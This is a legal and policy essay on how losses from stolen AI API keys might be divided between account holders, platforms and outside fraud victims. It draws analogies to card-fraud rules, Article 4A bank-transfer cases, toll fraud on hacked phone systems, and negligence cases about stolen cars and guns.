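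*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares how countries handled disputes over cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund a customer who denied a withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there became lax and then suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less. The countries differed in many ways, but the result fits the incentives well, since a bank that can turn away complaints has little reason to find out what caused them.

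A more recent comparison suggests the opposite. According to the Nilson Report, the United States has about two fifths of the world's card fraud losses but roughly a quarter of its card spending. American law disregards the customer's negligence when assigning these losses. However, American banks adopted chips about a decade after European ones and still rarely require a PIN for credit cards, which alone could explain much of the difference.

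The British refund data can't settle the question either. Banks refused only a small share of claims for lack of caution, but they have to prove gross negligence to do so. The low refusal rate might mean that customers were careful, or that banks were reluctant to allege negligence they would have to prove. TSB, a British bank, promised to refund innocent fraud victims in 2019, five years before its rivals had to, but this doesn't provide a clean test. Its customers chose TSB, possibly for that promise, and a bank that pays for every fraud also tries harder to prevent it. If TSB's customers lost less, nobody could tell whether they or the bank had been more careful.

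None of this research involved businesses or software keys. A firm with an engineer on staff can do more to protect a secret than a pensioner can, so covering all of its losses might reduce its care more than it would a pensioner's. Even with a full refund, losing a key is unpleasant, because the firm has to replace it everywhere and its product may stop working in the meantime.

### What carries over to API keys

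Stolen AI keys and stolen payment credentials create the same basic situation. A stranger uses a leaked secret, the provider sees every use as it happens, and the owner often finds out late. The payment rules on proof transfer especially well. A platform's log shows that somebody used a valid key, but like a record of a correct password, it proves little about who that was. Regulation Z's definition of unauthorized use is also useful because it covers only uses that gave the cardholder no benefit. A similar rule would prevent a firm from disclaiming calls whose answers went into its own product.

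Regulation Z also lets anyone report a card theft, not only the cardholder. If the same rule applied to keys, a warning from a researcher who found one on a public website would end the owner's liability for later misuse, and the platform would have a good reason to deactivate the key at once.

These laws seldom directly help a firm whose key is stolen. If a thief uses the key to make $80,000 worth of calls, the platform charges the firm's credit card, but the thief never uses the card. The firm gave the platform its card to pay for the account's usage, which under the platform's terms includes the thief's calls. The card issuer could reasonably conclude that the platform had authority to make the charge.

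One reason these rules are harder to copy for stolen keys is that the thief takes computing time instead of money. A bank can sometimes freeze stolen money in the account it went to, or charge a purchase back to the shop, but computing time is gone once a model has run. A platform that refunds the bill also has no receiving firm to share the cost, so the British half-and-half split has no natural second payer. Splitting the bill with a separate model developer would charge a company that didn't open an account for the thief.

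A credit card also has a credit limit, so an issuer that must absorb nearly all the fraud still knows roughly the most it can lose. An AI account may have no such limit. If platforms had to refund everything above $50, they would probably put low caps on new accounts and make customers ask for more. The caps would hardly affect a firm that spends $200 a month, but they might stop a growing company's service during its busiest week. That risk is the strongest argument against moving the whole loss to the platform.

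Most payment rules were written for households, and a $50 limit is hard to justify for a company that can absorb a loss of $1 million, like Jet Night's victim. Regulation Z's ten-card line is a more promising model because it would protect small firms automatically and let large ones negotiate. A platform would need another measure of size, such as normal monthly spending, because one key can serve a company of any size.

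### The invented bill under each rule

The table applies each rule to the $80,000 bill as though the rule covered API keys. It assumes that the firm is honest and learned of the theft shortly before reporting it at hour 30.

| Rule | Firm pays | Platform pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US credit cards | $0, because the key doesn't identify its user | $80,000 |
| US debit cards and transfers | $50 | $79,950 |
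| New EU rules, no gross negligence | Up to €50 | The rest |
| New EU rules, gross negligence | $60,000, the charges before the report | $20,000 |
| New EU rules, gross negligence, but the platform had reason to suspect fraud from hour 2 | $4,000 | $76,000 |
| UK refunds | Doesn't apply, because the thief made the calls | Doesn't apply |
| Singapore's waterfall | $80,000 if the platform, and any supplier next in line, met their duties | $80,000 if it failed in one |
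| Chip-card shift | $80,000 if it refused a safer kind of key | $80,000 if it offered none, or if both had upgraded |

The American results barely depend on how the key leaked. If the firm had read the alert at hour 2, it would still have reported within two business days and owed $50 under the debit rule. But two business days is a long reporting window for a stolen key, because at $2,000 an hour a thief can spend $96,000 in 48 hours.

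The EU rows also assume, in the platform's favour, that it has met a standard equivalent to strong customer authentication, perhaps by offering keys that work only from the firm's own servers. EU law normally requires this authentication, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. A bank that fails to require it can't charge an honest customer anything, however careless the customer was. An ordinary API key is a single secret, so a literal reading would make the platform pay every time. That would be a strange result for software that runs at night with nobody present to confirm each call.

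Who bears $60,000 of the loss then depends on whether the firm was grossly negligent. Publishing a secret key in public code looks a lot like leaving the PIN beside the card. Losing the key in a break-in at a supplier doesn't look grossly negligent, and the firm probably wouldn't owe even the €50, because it couldn't have detected the theft. The platform could reduce its share by suspending the key early, since such a large jump in spending would probably count as a reason to suspect fraud.

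Singapore's approach is the most certain but also the harshest, because one party bears the whole loss. Suppose its list of duties for platforms required a way for customers to disable their own keys but set no deadline for acting on a report. A platform that offered this and took ten hours to respond to a report would have met its duties, and the firm would owe all $80,000. If the list also set a one-hour deadline, the same platform would have to pay everything, including the $60,000 that built up before anyone complained. The EU's approach, which ends the customer's liability when it reports the theft, fits the facts better but invites a dispute over whether the firm was grossly negligent.

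A chip-style rule would suit Google's move from ordinary keys to keys bound to service accounts, because each side could avoid the loss by upgrading. But if the platform's own tools still didn't support the new keys, a firm could fairly object, as the merchants did about certification. Thieves would also move to the newer credentials, as the Polish taxi company's case suggests.

None of these rules shifts the outsider's $400,000 loss onto the firm or the platform, because they divide losses between a payer and a payment provider. But if the fraudster's messages persuaded a British consumer to transfer the money between UK accounts, the consumer could claim up to £85,000 (roughly $110,000) from the two banks involved, without having to learn that a stolen key was used. That would leave about $290,000 unreimbursed. An American persuaded to make the same transfer would usually get nothing under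 Regulation E, because the customer authorized it.

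## How losses are split between businesses: bank transfers and hacked phone systems

Most key holders are businesses, and the consumer limits on fraud losses mostly don't cover businesses. American law has dealt with stolen business credentials in two other areas. A statute on bank transfers initially places the loss on the bank, while a series of rulings on hacked office phone systems nearly always placed it on the customer.

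### The rule for business bank transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted, covers payments that businesses order from their banks. A bank can't see who sent an electronic payment order, just as an AI platform can't see who sent a call to its model, though Article 4A doesn't apply to those calls.

If the customer didn't authorize the order, the bank must refund the money with interest, under Minnesota Statutes' *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* (2024), which is that state's copy of section 204. To shift the loss to the customer, the bank has to meet the conditions of section 202, which appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*:

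1. The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders are genuine.
2. The procedure was commercially reasonable. A judge decides this by looking at the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
3. The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any recorded instruction from the customer that restricted payments.

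If a customer refuses a reasonable security procedure and agrees in a record to be bound by payment orders that pass a weaker one, it can't later argue that the weaker one was unreasonable.

Even if the bank meets all three conditions, the customer has a last defence under section 203 of Minnesota's statutes, *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* (2023). The customer must prove that the thief wasn't someone it had trusted with its payments, and didn't get into its systems or take the passwords from a source it controlled. Regardless of how careful it was, a firm pays if a virus took the password from its computer, but not if it can show that the thief got the password from the bank.

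A customer that is slow to report an unauthorized transfer loses only the interest on its refund, unless it waits more than a year. In *Rodriguez v. Branch Banking & Trust Company* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a bank can't shorten that year by contract. A Venezuelan family and its companies had lost over $850,000 to thieves, one of them allegedly a bank employee. The bank's contract gave them 30 days to report, but they had struggled for months to reach the bank by phone. AI customers have no comparable statute to override their contracts.

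### Patco: the bank that ignored its own warnings

Patco Construction, a small contractor in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff on Fridays, always from the same network address. Its largest payroll payment had been $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to order six payments in a week, totalling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered part of the money, and Patco lost the remaining $345,444.43.

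The bank's software gave every payment a risk score between 0 and 1,000. Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214, and the first theft scored 790. Nobody at the bank was reading the scores. A high score only prompted the security questions, and the bank already asked those for every payment over $1. Asking them so often gave malware that records keystrokes more chances to capture the answers.

In another federal appeals ruling, *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that these failures together made the bank's security commercially unreasonable. The bank could have reviewed the payments or phoned Patco but did neither. Its contract, which resembled today's AI terms, treated use of the password as proof of authorization and limited the bank's liability to gross negligence and six months' fees, but these terms did not protect the bank.

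The court left open whether a customer has duties of its own when the bank's security is unreasonable. Patco's own conduct was in dispute. The bank said it had offered email alerts, but Patco said it never saw them. Patco had also run anti-malware scans that deleted the file needed to show what the malware had captured. The bank settled later that year and repaid the loss with interest.

### Choice Escrow: the customer that refused a safeguard

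Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held money for people buying and selling property. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered a daily limit on transfers and "dual control", under which a second employee had to approve each payment. Choice declined both and signed a waiver for dual control.

In November 2009, after hearing about a scam, Choice asked whether the bank could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. Choice refused because one employee was often alone in the office. Four months later, a thief used an employee's login and software that imitated her computer to send $440,000 to Cyprus.

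In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit made Choice bear the whole loss. Choice had argued that a reasonable bank would have someone check each payment for anything unusual. The court said the law doesn't require this, and that the bank had shown it would be impracticable with about 400,000 checking accounts. It also found that Choice could have used dual control easily enough, since the second approval could come hours after the first.

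The rulings are consistent, and the Eighth Circuit cited *Patco* for a fuller account of the law. BancorpSouth had explained a safeguard that would probably have stopped the theft, and Choice had refused it in writing. Choice's payments also ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, so $440,000 didn't stand out, while the thefts from Patco looked nothing like its payroll. Patco's bank, Ocean Bank, had also received a warning from its own system before it paid.

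Two federal appeals courts disagree about whether a limit on transfers or withdrawals is a security procedure under Article 4A. The Eighth Circuit counted a daily transfer limit as one, which Choice hadn't disputed, but the First Circuit wrote in a footnote that withdrawal limits are not. The First Circuit's reading of the statute is better because a limit reduces the loss without checking who sent the order. A rule that adapts Article 4A to API keys should therefore mention spending caps explicitly.

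Choice may also have had to pay the bank's legal fees. The Eighth Circuit allowed the bank to claim them under an indemnity in the contract, because Article 4A doesn't deal with fees. It didn't decide whether the same indemnity could have made Choice repay a loss that the statute puts on the bank, though the trial judge had thought it could not.

### Later rulings

A bank can't rely on section 202 if it never agreed on a qualifying security procedure with its customer. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a 2012 case, *Chavez v. Mercantil Commercebank*, in which someone allegedly impersonated a customer at a branch and had $329,500 sent to the Dominican Republic. The contract offered a choice of security procedures, but the Eleventh Circuit found that the parties hadn't agreed on one that qualified.

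In a more recent case, the same requirement helped a bank. In May 2025 a caller posing as a fraud officer at Fifth Third Bank obtained the login of a customer, Hegira Health. Someone then switched the account from dual approval to single approval, and 14 transfers totalling about $2.09 million went to recipients who shared one Miami address. Hegira argued that the bank's fraud software should have caught this. A Michigan federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 because Hegira hadn't alleged that it and the bank had agreed to use that software as a security procedure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026).

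This result fits awkwardly with *Patco*. If only promised monitoring counts, a bank is better off monitoring without promising to. AI platforms' contracts already promise very little, so a rule for stolen keys that copied this part of Article 4A would rarely make the platforms liable.

*Studco v. 1st Advantage* raises a similar problem under a different section, which covers the bank that receives a transfer. A credit union had accepted payments for an account whose holder's name didn't match the name on the order. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the Fourth Circuit required that an individual employee actually know of the mismatch, and rejected liability for what the institution should have known. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025). If the same standard applied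 to stolen keys, a platform could avoid knowing about a theft by letting software handle all its alerts.

A court can still find that a bank lacked good faith. In *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* (2011), a Michigan federal judge ruled against the bank, which had allowed $5 million in overdrafts from an account that usually had a zero balance. Those overdrafts are probably the nearest banking equivalent to a $200-a-month AI customer suddenly spending $2,000 an hour.

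New York tightened its definition of a security procedure on June 3, 2026. Requiring an order to come from a known email address, network address or phone number is no longer enough by itself, according to the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025). A platform that accepted any request from the firm's usual address would fail this test, but one that also required a key would probably pass.

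### Hacked office phone systems

In the 1980s and 1990s, thieves stole long-distance calls from businesses by breaking into their switchboards, known as private branch exchanges. Many switchboards let travelling staff call in, enter a code and get an outside line that the company paid for. Thieves guessed the codes, sometimes by trying numbers by hand, and used the lines to call abroad. A toll-fraud notice from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telephone regulator (FCC, 1994), gave estimates of $1 billion to $5 billion a year for all telephone fraud, in an industry that billed about $175 billion.

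A hacked phone system is a closer match for a stolen API key than a bank theft is, because the thief runs up charges for a metered service. Long-distance companies had to file their terms, called tariffs, with the FCC, and courts enforced a filed tariff almost like a statute. AT&T's tariff made customers pay for calls that originated at their numbers, with no exception for unauthorized calls.

In *American Tel. & Tel. v. Jiffy Lube Intern* (1993), AT&T sued an oil-change chain for calls that strangers had made through the remote-access feature of its phone system. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for AT&T. Two years later, in *AT&T Corp. v. Community Health Group*, the customers had not chosen AT&T as their long-distance company, and they said they had relied on the anti-fraud expertise of the firms that installed and maintained their phone system. They also lost,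 partly because they had taken no protective measures until after they heard about the unusual calls.

The FCC reached the same result when customers complained to it. AT&T had warned Chartways about a surge of calls to Pakistan from its switchboard, and Chartways replied that the calls were unauthorized. The FCC held in 1993 that Chartways owed the charges, because it could have restricted its switchboard and had done nothing. United Artists, which owned payphones, won its case because the FCC found that it had never ordered AT&T's service for the disputed calls. It had also ordered blocks on its lines, watched for suspicious calls and reported them. An API customer can't make the argument that won the case, because it did order the platform's service.

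### The proposal to share the loss

Pacific Mutual, an insurance company that AT&T had charged for hacked calls, asked the FCC to divide such losses among users, carriers and equipment suppliers. Supporters of the petition said the existing system was slow. Perkin-Elmer, a maker of scientific instruments, said AT&T had assured it of a credit but then took two years to investigate $250,000 of unauthorized calls.

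A securities industry group proposed that carriers be required to sell monitoring at a price based on cost. A carrier would bear the loss if it failed to warn the customer within 30 minutes of traffic passing a preset level, or failed to restrict service when the customer asked. The customer would bear the loss if it hadn't bought the monitoring or had ignored a warning. The group argued that carriers had cracked down on calling-card fraud but neglected switchboard fraud, which cost them nothing. The group's members had an interest in making this argument because they were paying for hacked calls, but federal law did limit what a customer owed on a stolen calling card, and no similar limit covered calls made through a hacked switchboard.

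In late 1993 the FCC proposed rules that would treat a tariff as unreasonable if it recognised no duty to warn customers about fraud, and would require written warnings with equipment. It never adopted a rule on the duty to warn. In 1996 it held in another dispute that AT&T had no such duty, and in 2001 it refused to let a customer rely on the proposal.

In the FCC's *Gerri Murphy Realty, Inc. v. AT&T Corporation* (2001), the customer was a Georgia real-estate agency. In September 1999 AT&T noticed a burst of calls through the agency's phone system to places AT&T associated with fraud, and phoned the agency. The suspicious calls continued for several days, and the two sides disagreed about why. AT&T then claimed $90,270.89 from the agency.

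By then AT&T sold the kind of protection customers had asked for. Its default plan limited a customer's liability to $25,000 for calls made before AT&T gave notice, and halved the charges if the customer spotted the fraud first. A better plan lowered the limit to $2,000, and under the best one the customer owed nothing for calls made up to two hours after notice. The FCC pointed to these options when it upheld the tariff, but it also held that AT&T didn't have to tell customers about the better plans. That makes it hard to treat the customer agency's failure to buy one as a choice.

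Courts elsewhere have sometimes sided with the customer. SecureLogix's *Firm Avoids a Toll Fraud Charge* (2014) reports that an English firm did not have to pay a £35,000 bill because the court found its provider's security inadequate. SecureLogix, which sells phone security, said it was the first such ruling it could recall seeing in the press.

The American rulings give platforms less support than their results suggest. The FCC stressed in 2001 that the agency in the case had installed its phone system without consulting AT&T, and that nothing showed AT&T could restrict access to it. An AI platform has much more control, since it issues the key and can switch it off, although like AT&T it may have to ask whether a sudden surge in use is genuine.

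### A test for stolen keys

Article 4A and the better parts of the record on hacked phone systems suggest that liability should depend on whether the provider offered a reasonable safeguard, whether the customer declined it, and whether the provider acted on what it saw.

A key alone would probably not meet the banking standard for an account that can spend $48,000 a day. American bank regulators said in 2005 that one factor, such as a password, wasn't enough for high-risk transactions, and a key is one factor. The equivalent safeguard for a platform would be a key that works only from the customer's servers, together with a spending cap. Similar providers' practices also matter under Article 4A. OpenAI and Anthropic offered hard caps before Google did, which would have counted against Google in early 2026.

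A customer should count as having declined a safeguard only in circumstances like those in *Choice Escrow*, where the bank explained the option twice and kept a signed refusal. A spending cap that is only available in a settings menu is closer to the email alerts in *Patco*, which customers could find only by going through two tabs and several more steps. The customer may also have a good reason to refuse a cap. The invented firm would struggle to call a $1,000 cap unworkable, since that is five times its normal monthly spending. A company like METR, whose usage jumps for legitimate reasons, could make that argument more convincingly.

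The requirement that the provider act on its own warnings rests mainly on *Patco* and *Experi-Metal*, and recent rulings give it little support. It is still worth including for keys, because the platform earns money from the thief's calls until somebody stops them. The rule need only require the platform to contact the customer in a way that someone is likely to notice, and to pause an account whose spending has risen several thousandfold unless the customer has said it expects the increase.

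### The invented case with and without a cap

The table shows how Article 4A's approach would apply to the $80,000 bill if a spending cap counts as a security procedure, the key leaked from the firm's side, and the platform should have acted within one hour of the report.

| Situation | Firm pays | Platform pays | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform offers no cap | $0 | $80,000 | A bare key isn't reasonable security for this account |
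| The platform explains a $1,000 cap and the firm refuses it in writing | $62,000 | $18,000 | The firm chose the risk, but its report at hour 30 was an instruction to stop |
| The firm sets a $1,000 cap and the platform lets spending pass it | $1,000 | $79,000 | The platform ignored the firm's instruction |

A cap that the firm could have found but nobody pointed out belongs in the first row. If the firm could have deleted its own key at hour 30, the platform could fairly argue for reducing the $18,000.

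The first row is too generous to the firm. Under Article 4A, a customer that reports late loses only the interest on its refund, but this firm ignored an alert for 28 hours while the bill grew by $56,000. *Patco* left room for a court to reduce the refund in such a case. If the rule gave the firm 12 hours to respond to an alert, enough to cover a night's sleep, the firm would pay the $32,000 that built up between hours 14 and 30, and the platform would pay $48,000. That seems fairer, provided the alert was hard to miss.

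The securities group's proposal from the 1990s would split the loss differently. If the warning level was the firm's normal monthly spending, which the thief passed after six minutes, the platform had to send its warning by minute 36, when the bill stood at $1,200. The alert went out at hour 2. The platform would pay the $2,800 that built up in between and the $20,000 charged after the firm asked it to stop. The firm would pay the other $57,200. Under AT&T's tariff without a protection plan, the firm would have paid all $80,000.

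Suppose the firm had refused the cap, but a thief stole the key from a monitoring service that stored it. Under Section 203, liability depends on whether the thief got the secret from "a source controlled by the customer", and a supplier's database arguably isn't one. Read literally, this would let the firm avoid the whole bill, even though it chose the supplier and gave it the key. The customers in *Community Health Group* got no such relief for relying on their equipment suppliers. A better rule for keys would treat a supplier the firm chose as part of the firm's side, and leave the firm to recover what it can under the supplier's contract. If the platform itself leaked the key, the firm should owe nothing, regardless of what it had refused.

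## When the account holder or platform must pay an outsider harmed by the thief

The rules on cards, bank transfers and hacked phone systems offer little to the outsider in the invented case, who lost $400,000 and isn't a customer of the firm or the platform. With the fraudster out of reach, the outsider's most obvious way to get compensation is to sue both companies for negligence.

The outsider has to establish five things against each company:

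- **Duty:** the law required the company to take care for the benefit of people like the outsider.
- **Breach:** the company failed to take reasonable care.
- **Factual cause:** the loss wouldn't have happened without that failure.
- **Foreseeability:** the loss was the kind of harm a careful company would have guarded against.
- **Loss:** the law compensates this kind of loss.

Breach is often the easiest step to prove. Providers tell customers to keep keys out of public code, and restricting a key takes minutes, so a firm that published an unrestricted key would struggle to show that it acted reasonably. The platform would also find it hard to defend its ten hours of inaction after the theft report. But if a supplier lost the key, the firm may not have been careless, and the outsider would have to sue the supplier. The other steps are harder to prove, mostly because a criminal's actions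 came between the companies' conduct and the loss.

### Cars stolen with the key inside

Courts have argued over a similar problem for more than a century. In *Ross v. Hartman* (D.C. Cir. 1943), an employee left a truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, expecting a garage attendant to bring it in for the night. Within two hours, somebody drove it away and ran over the plaintiff.

The court held the truck's owner liable. A local ordinance required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the judges concluded that it was meant to protect people on the streets, not just to prevent theft, since it didn't require anyone to lock a bicycle. Breaking the ordinance was therefore negligence. The thief's crime was "not an intelligible reason for excusing the defendant", because the risk of such a crime made the employee's conduct negligent. The court overruled its own 1916 decision to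 reach this result.

The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Mary Stanley had parked in downtown San Francisco and left the key in the car. A thief driving it hit a motorcyclist about fifteen minutes later and three miles away. San Francisco had a similar ordinance, but the city had specified that violations would have no bearing on civil lawsuits.

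Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a car owner has no duty to protect the public from a thief's bad driving unless a statute creates one. Owners may lend their cars to anyone they have no reason to think incompetent. Lending a car certainly puts another driver on the road, while leaving the key in it only might, so Stanley had created less risk than she could lawfully have created by lending hers. Traynor accepted that she had been careless with her own property. He also left room for exceptions, such as a car left outside a school.

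Two judges dissented. They thought that leaving a key in a car on a busy street at rush hour was almost an invitation to steal the car, and that a jury should decide whether a crash was a foreseeable result.

The outsider in the invented case has no equivalent of the *Ross* ordinance, because no general American statute requires businesses to guard their AI keys for the public's safety. The provider's contract does require businesses to guard their keys, but an outsider can't normally enforce it. The claim therefore resembles *Richards* more than *Ross*.

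### Where the car cases stand now

California later relied more on Traynor's exceptions. In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), its Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of a heavy truck that an employee had left overnight, with the key inside, in an area known for heavy drinking. Tennessee's Supreme Court went further in *McClenahan v. Cooley* (1991), letting a jury decide an ordinary parking-lot case without relying on any statute.

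Even courts that accept such claims set limits. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, a thief took a truck from a business lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later, south of Petersburg, Virginia. The plaintiffs could not rely on *Ross* because the crash was too remote in time, place and circumstances.

Canada has a clearer test, which its Supreme Court set out in *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018). Two teenagers who had been drinking found an unlocked car at a garage, with the keys in the ashtray. One drove it without a licence, and his passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. The jury put 37% of the blame on the garage, 30% on the driver's mother, who had supplied some of the alcohol, 23% on the driver and 10% on the passenger.

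The garage won on appeal, by seven judges to two. The majority held that a business is liable only if it should have foreseen both the theft and the unsafe driving. The garage could have foreseen a theft, but there was no evidence that a thief was likely to be a teenager or to drive dangerously.

For a leaked key, this test requires that both the theft and the harm to other people were foreseeable. The theft is easy to foresee, because providers warn about it and thieves search for exposed keys. It is less clear that harm to others is foreseeable. The firm could cite Sysdig's finding that nearly all the prompts it analysed were role-playing. The outsider could answer with Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 or Google's warnings about cheap automated attacks.

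### Stolen guns

A gun is more obviously dangerous than a car. *Car garage does not owe duty to teenager injured in stolen car* (Wilbur, 2018) reports that the garage's lawyer said the Canadian ruling had confirmed that a motor vehicle isn't like a loaded gun. Even so, people harmed with stolen guns often lose their lawsuits.

In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), teenagers took a pistol from an unlocked truck and one of them accidentally shot another. Montana's Supreme Court held that gun owners owe the public a duty to store their weapons safely. It still ruled for the owner because it found the thefts and the careless handling of the gun unforeseeable and therefore a superseding cause.

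The result can change if the defendant knew of the danger. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a homeowner who let her partner's son come and go unsupervised, despite his history of violence, could owe a duty to a police officer he shot with a gun from her house. An account holder rarely knows anything about the thief, so this reasoning would mostly apply after a warning that someone was already misusing the key.

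Under a 2005 US federal law, an owner who locks up a handgun, or fits it with a device that stops it firing, is generally immune from lawsuits if someone takes it without permission and commits a crime with it. A similar rule for API keys could protect a firm that had restricted its key, and it would be easier to apply than a general test of reasonable care.

### The risk that made the conduct careless

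American judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and lawyers. The dissent in *Richards* quoted section 449 of the first Restatement of Torts. Under that section, if an act is negligent because of the chance of a crime, the crime doesn't excuse the person who was negligent.

The Restatement (Third) keeps this idea. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably enables someone else's misconduct, for example by making the instrument of the harm available. Under Section 34, when a later act, such as a crime, also helps to cause the harm, the careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.

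Liability therefore depends largely on why leaking a key is careless. If the only reason is that a thief could run up a bill, the fraud against the outsider falls outside the risk that made the leak careless, and the firm isn't liable for it. Traynor treated Stanley's carelessness this way, as a failure to look after her own property. If another reason is that criminals use AI models against other people, the fraud is within the risk.

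Providers' warnings partly support both readings. Anthropic compares a key to a credit card, which suggests a risk to the owner's money, while OpenAI also warns of activity that breaks its terms, which forbid fraud. As reports of criminal use accumulate, firms will find it harder to contest the second reading.

### Is a leaked key like a car key?

The best argument for the comparison is that both kinds of key work for anyone who holds them, and the owner can easily protect them while a stranger who gets hurt cannot. A driver who realises that the car has gone can usually only call the police, but a firm may be able to disable a stolen API key remotely in a minute. A firm that reads the alert and leaves the key working therefore has less excuse than Stanley did.

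But a car directly causes the injury in a crash, while a model produces text or pictures that a fraudster still has to use on somebody. A thief can also copy a key and sell access to thousands of people, whereas a stolen car can be in only one place at a time. The owner of one key could therefore face claims from more victims than any car thief could injure.

Courts worry about making defendants pay outsiders for harm that someone else caused. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had been careless in marketing and distributing them. New York's top court refused to recognise a duty, partly because there could be thousands of plaintiffs and partly because the chain from manufacturer to killer had so many links. The judges wanted evidence that the manufacturers were a direct link in that chain and "realistically in a position to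 prevent the wrongs". The Ninth Circuit summarised this reasoning in a June 2025 order, *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc*.

A small firm that has lost its key could use *Hamilton* as a defence. That would be harder for the platform, because all the thief's requests pass through its computers and it can stop them at any time.

### When the company made the theft easy

The platform is more like a carmaker than a car owner, because it decides how easy a credential is to steal and use. In the case before the Ninth Circuit, Hyundai Motor America and Kia America had sold 25 models between 2011 and 2022 without an engine immobiliser, a device that stops a car from starting without the right key. In 2020 teenagers posted videos showing how to start these cars with a USB connector, often in under a minute. Thefts rose sharply, and seventeen cities and towns sued over the cost of the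 crimes and crashes that followed.

In their motion to dismiss, Kia and Hyundai argued that the thieves' acts were superseding causes and that no special relationship obliged them to protect the cities. The trial judge let the negligence claims continue because the danger was foreseeable and the burden of fitting anti-theft devices was "relatively slight". A divided appeals panel agreed with the judge on the Ohio and Wisconsin cities' claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities' Negligence Claims* (2025). It was less sure about New York law and referred the question of duty to that state's top court. The court never answered because the case settled on April 3, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had urged the court to reject the duty.

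An outsider could make a similar argument against a platform whose keys work from anywhere, with no cap and no automatic pause. Immobilisers were standard in the car industry by the 1990s, and the cities could point out that the same companies fitted them to more expensive models. Key restrictions and caps are also common now, though customers usually have to switch them on. The argument is weaker for harm to outsiders than for the bill the thief runs up, because a fraudster may never send enough messages to reach a cap.

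New York's top court has since shown how hard it can be to connect a company's design to a stranger's crime. Families of the victims of the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket had argued in lawsuits that social media platforms radicalised the gunman. On November 23, 2026, the court dismissed the lawsuits by four votes to three (Roy, 2026, *Social media companies not liable for 2022 Buffalo mass shooter*). The majority held that the families hadn't adequately alleged that defects in the platforms caused the shooting. Judge Caitlin Halligan stressed that the gunman had done extensive research and planning of his own.

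An outsider has a shorter chain of causation to prove than the families did if the fraudster sent them the model's words directly. But if the fraudster used the model only for background research, a court could easily treat the fraudster's own planning as the real cause of the harm.

### Limits on claims for purely financial loss

Even if the fraud was foreseeable, the outsider may not have a negligence claim, because the loss was financial, not an injury or property damage. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the Restatement's general duty of care covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. For purely financial loss, American law starts from the rule that people have no general duty to avoid causing it by accident. Courts make exceptions, often where the two sides had dealings with each other, but the outsider had none with the firm or the platform.

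One reason for the limit is that financial losses spread easily. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover income they lost when residents moved away, because it saw no sensible way to limit which losses could be recovered.

*Huggins v. Citibank* (2003) is closer to a stolen-key case. An impostor got credit cards in Huggins's name, and Huggins argued that the banks should have checked who was applying. South Carolina's Supreme Court found the harm foreseeable but held that the banks owed him no duty, because he wasn't their customer. A fraud victim with no connection to the account holder or the platform could lose for the same reason.

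Some courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees to sue a hospital group for financial losses after thieves stole their personal data. The employer had created the risk by requiring employees to hand over the data and storing it without adequate protection. The firm with the leaked key had also created a risk, but unlike UPMC, it had not asked the outsider for anything.

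The women in the Storm-2139 pictures would face a different obstacle, because their main loss is distress and damage to their reputation, and many states allow negligence claims for distress alone only in narrow circumstances. If a thief's use of a model led to a physical injury, the financial-loss rule wouldn't apply, and the questions would again be whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the thief's crime relieves the account holder or platform of liability.

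### What the stolen key added

An outsider who gets past all of this must still show that the fraud probably wouldn't have happened if the firm had kept its key safe. This is difficult if the fraudster could have bought an ordinary subscription and used it to write the same messages.

Car cases seldom raise the question of whether the victim would have been harmed anyway. The thief who took the truck in *Ross* might have found another one, but that truck probably wouldn't have hit the same person. A fraudster who had already chosen a victim, however, could have sent the same messages from any account.

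The answer depends on what the account gave the thief:

| What the thief gained | Could the thief have got it elsewhere? | Effect on the outsider's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary access to a model | Yes, from a cheap subscription or a free model run on the thief's own computer | Weak, because the fraud would probably have happened anyway |
| Free use | Not needed for a few hundred messages; valuable for long videos or mass campaigns | Matters only if the cost would have stopped the fraud |
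| Anonymity | Often, through a reseller or an account opened with false details | Helps if a fraudster with a traceable account would have given up |
| Reduced safeguards or vetted access | Often not | Strong, because the account supplied the capability |

The last row covers more accounts than it may seem to. Microsoft lets approved Azure customers turn down some content filters, and OpenAI asks organisations to verify their identity before they can use certain models. A thief with such a customer's key can do things an anonymous buyer can't. The customer's duty of care should arguably be higher, because it knew the provider had given it access that most people don't have.

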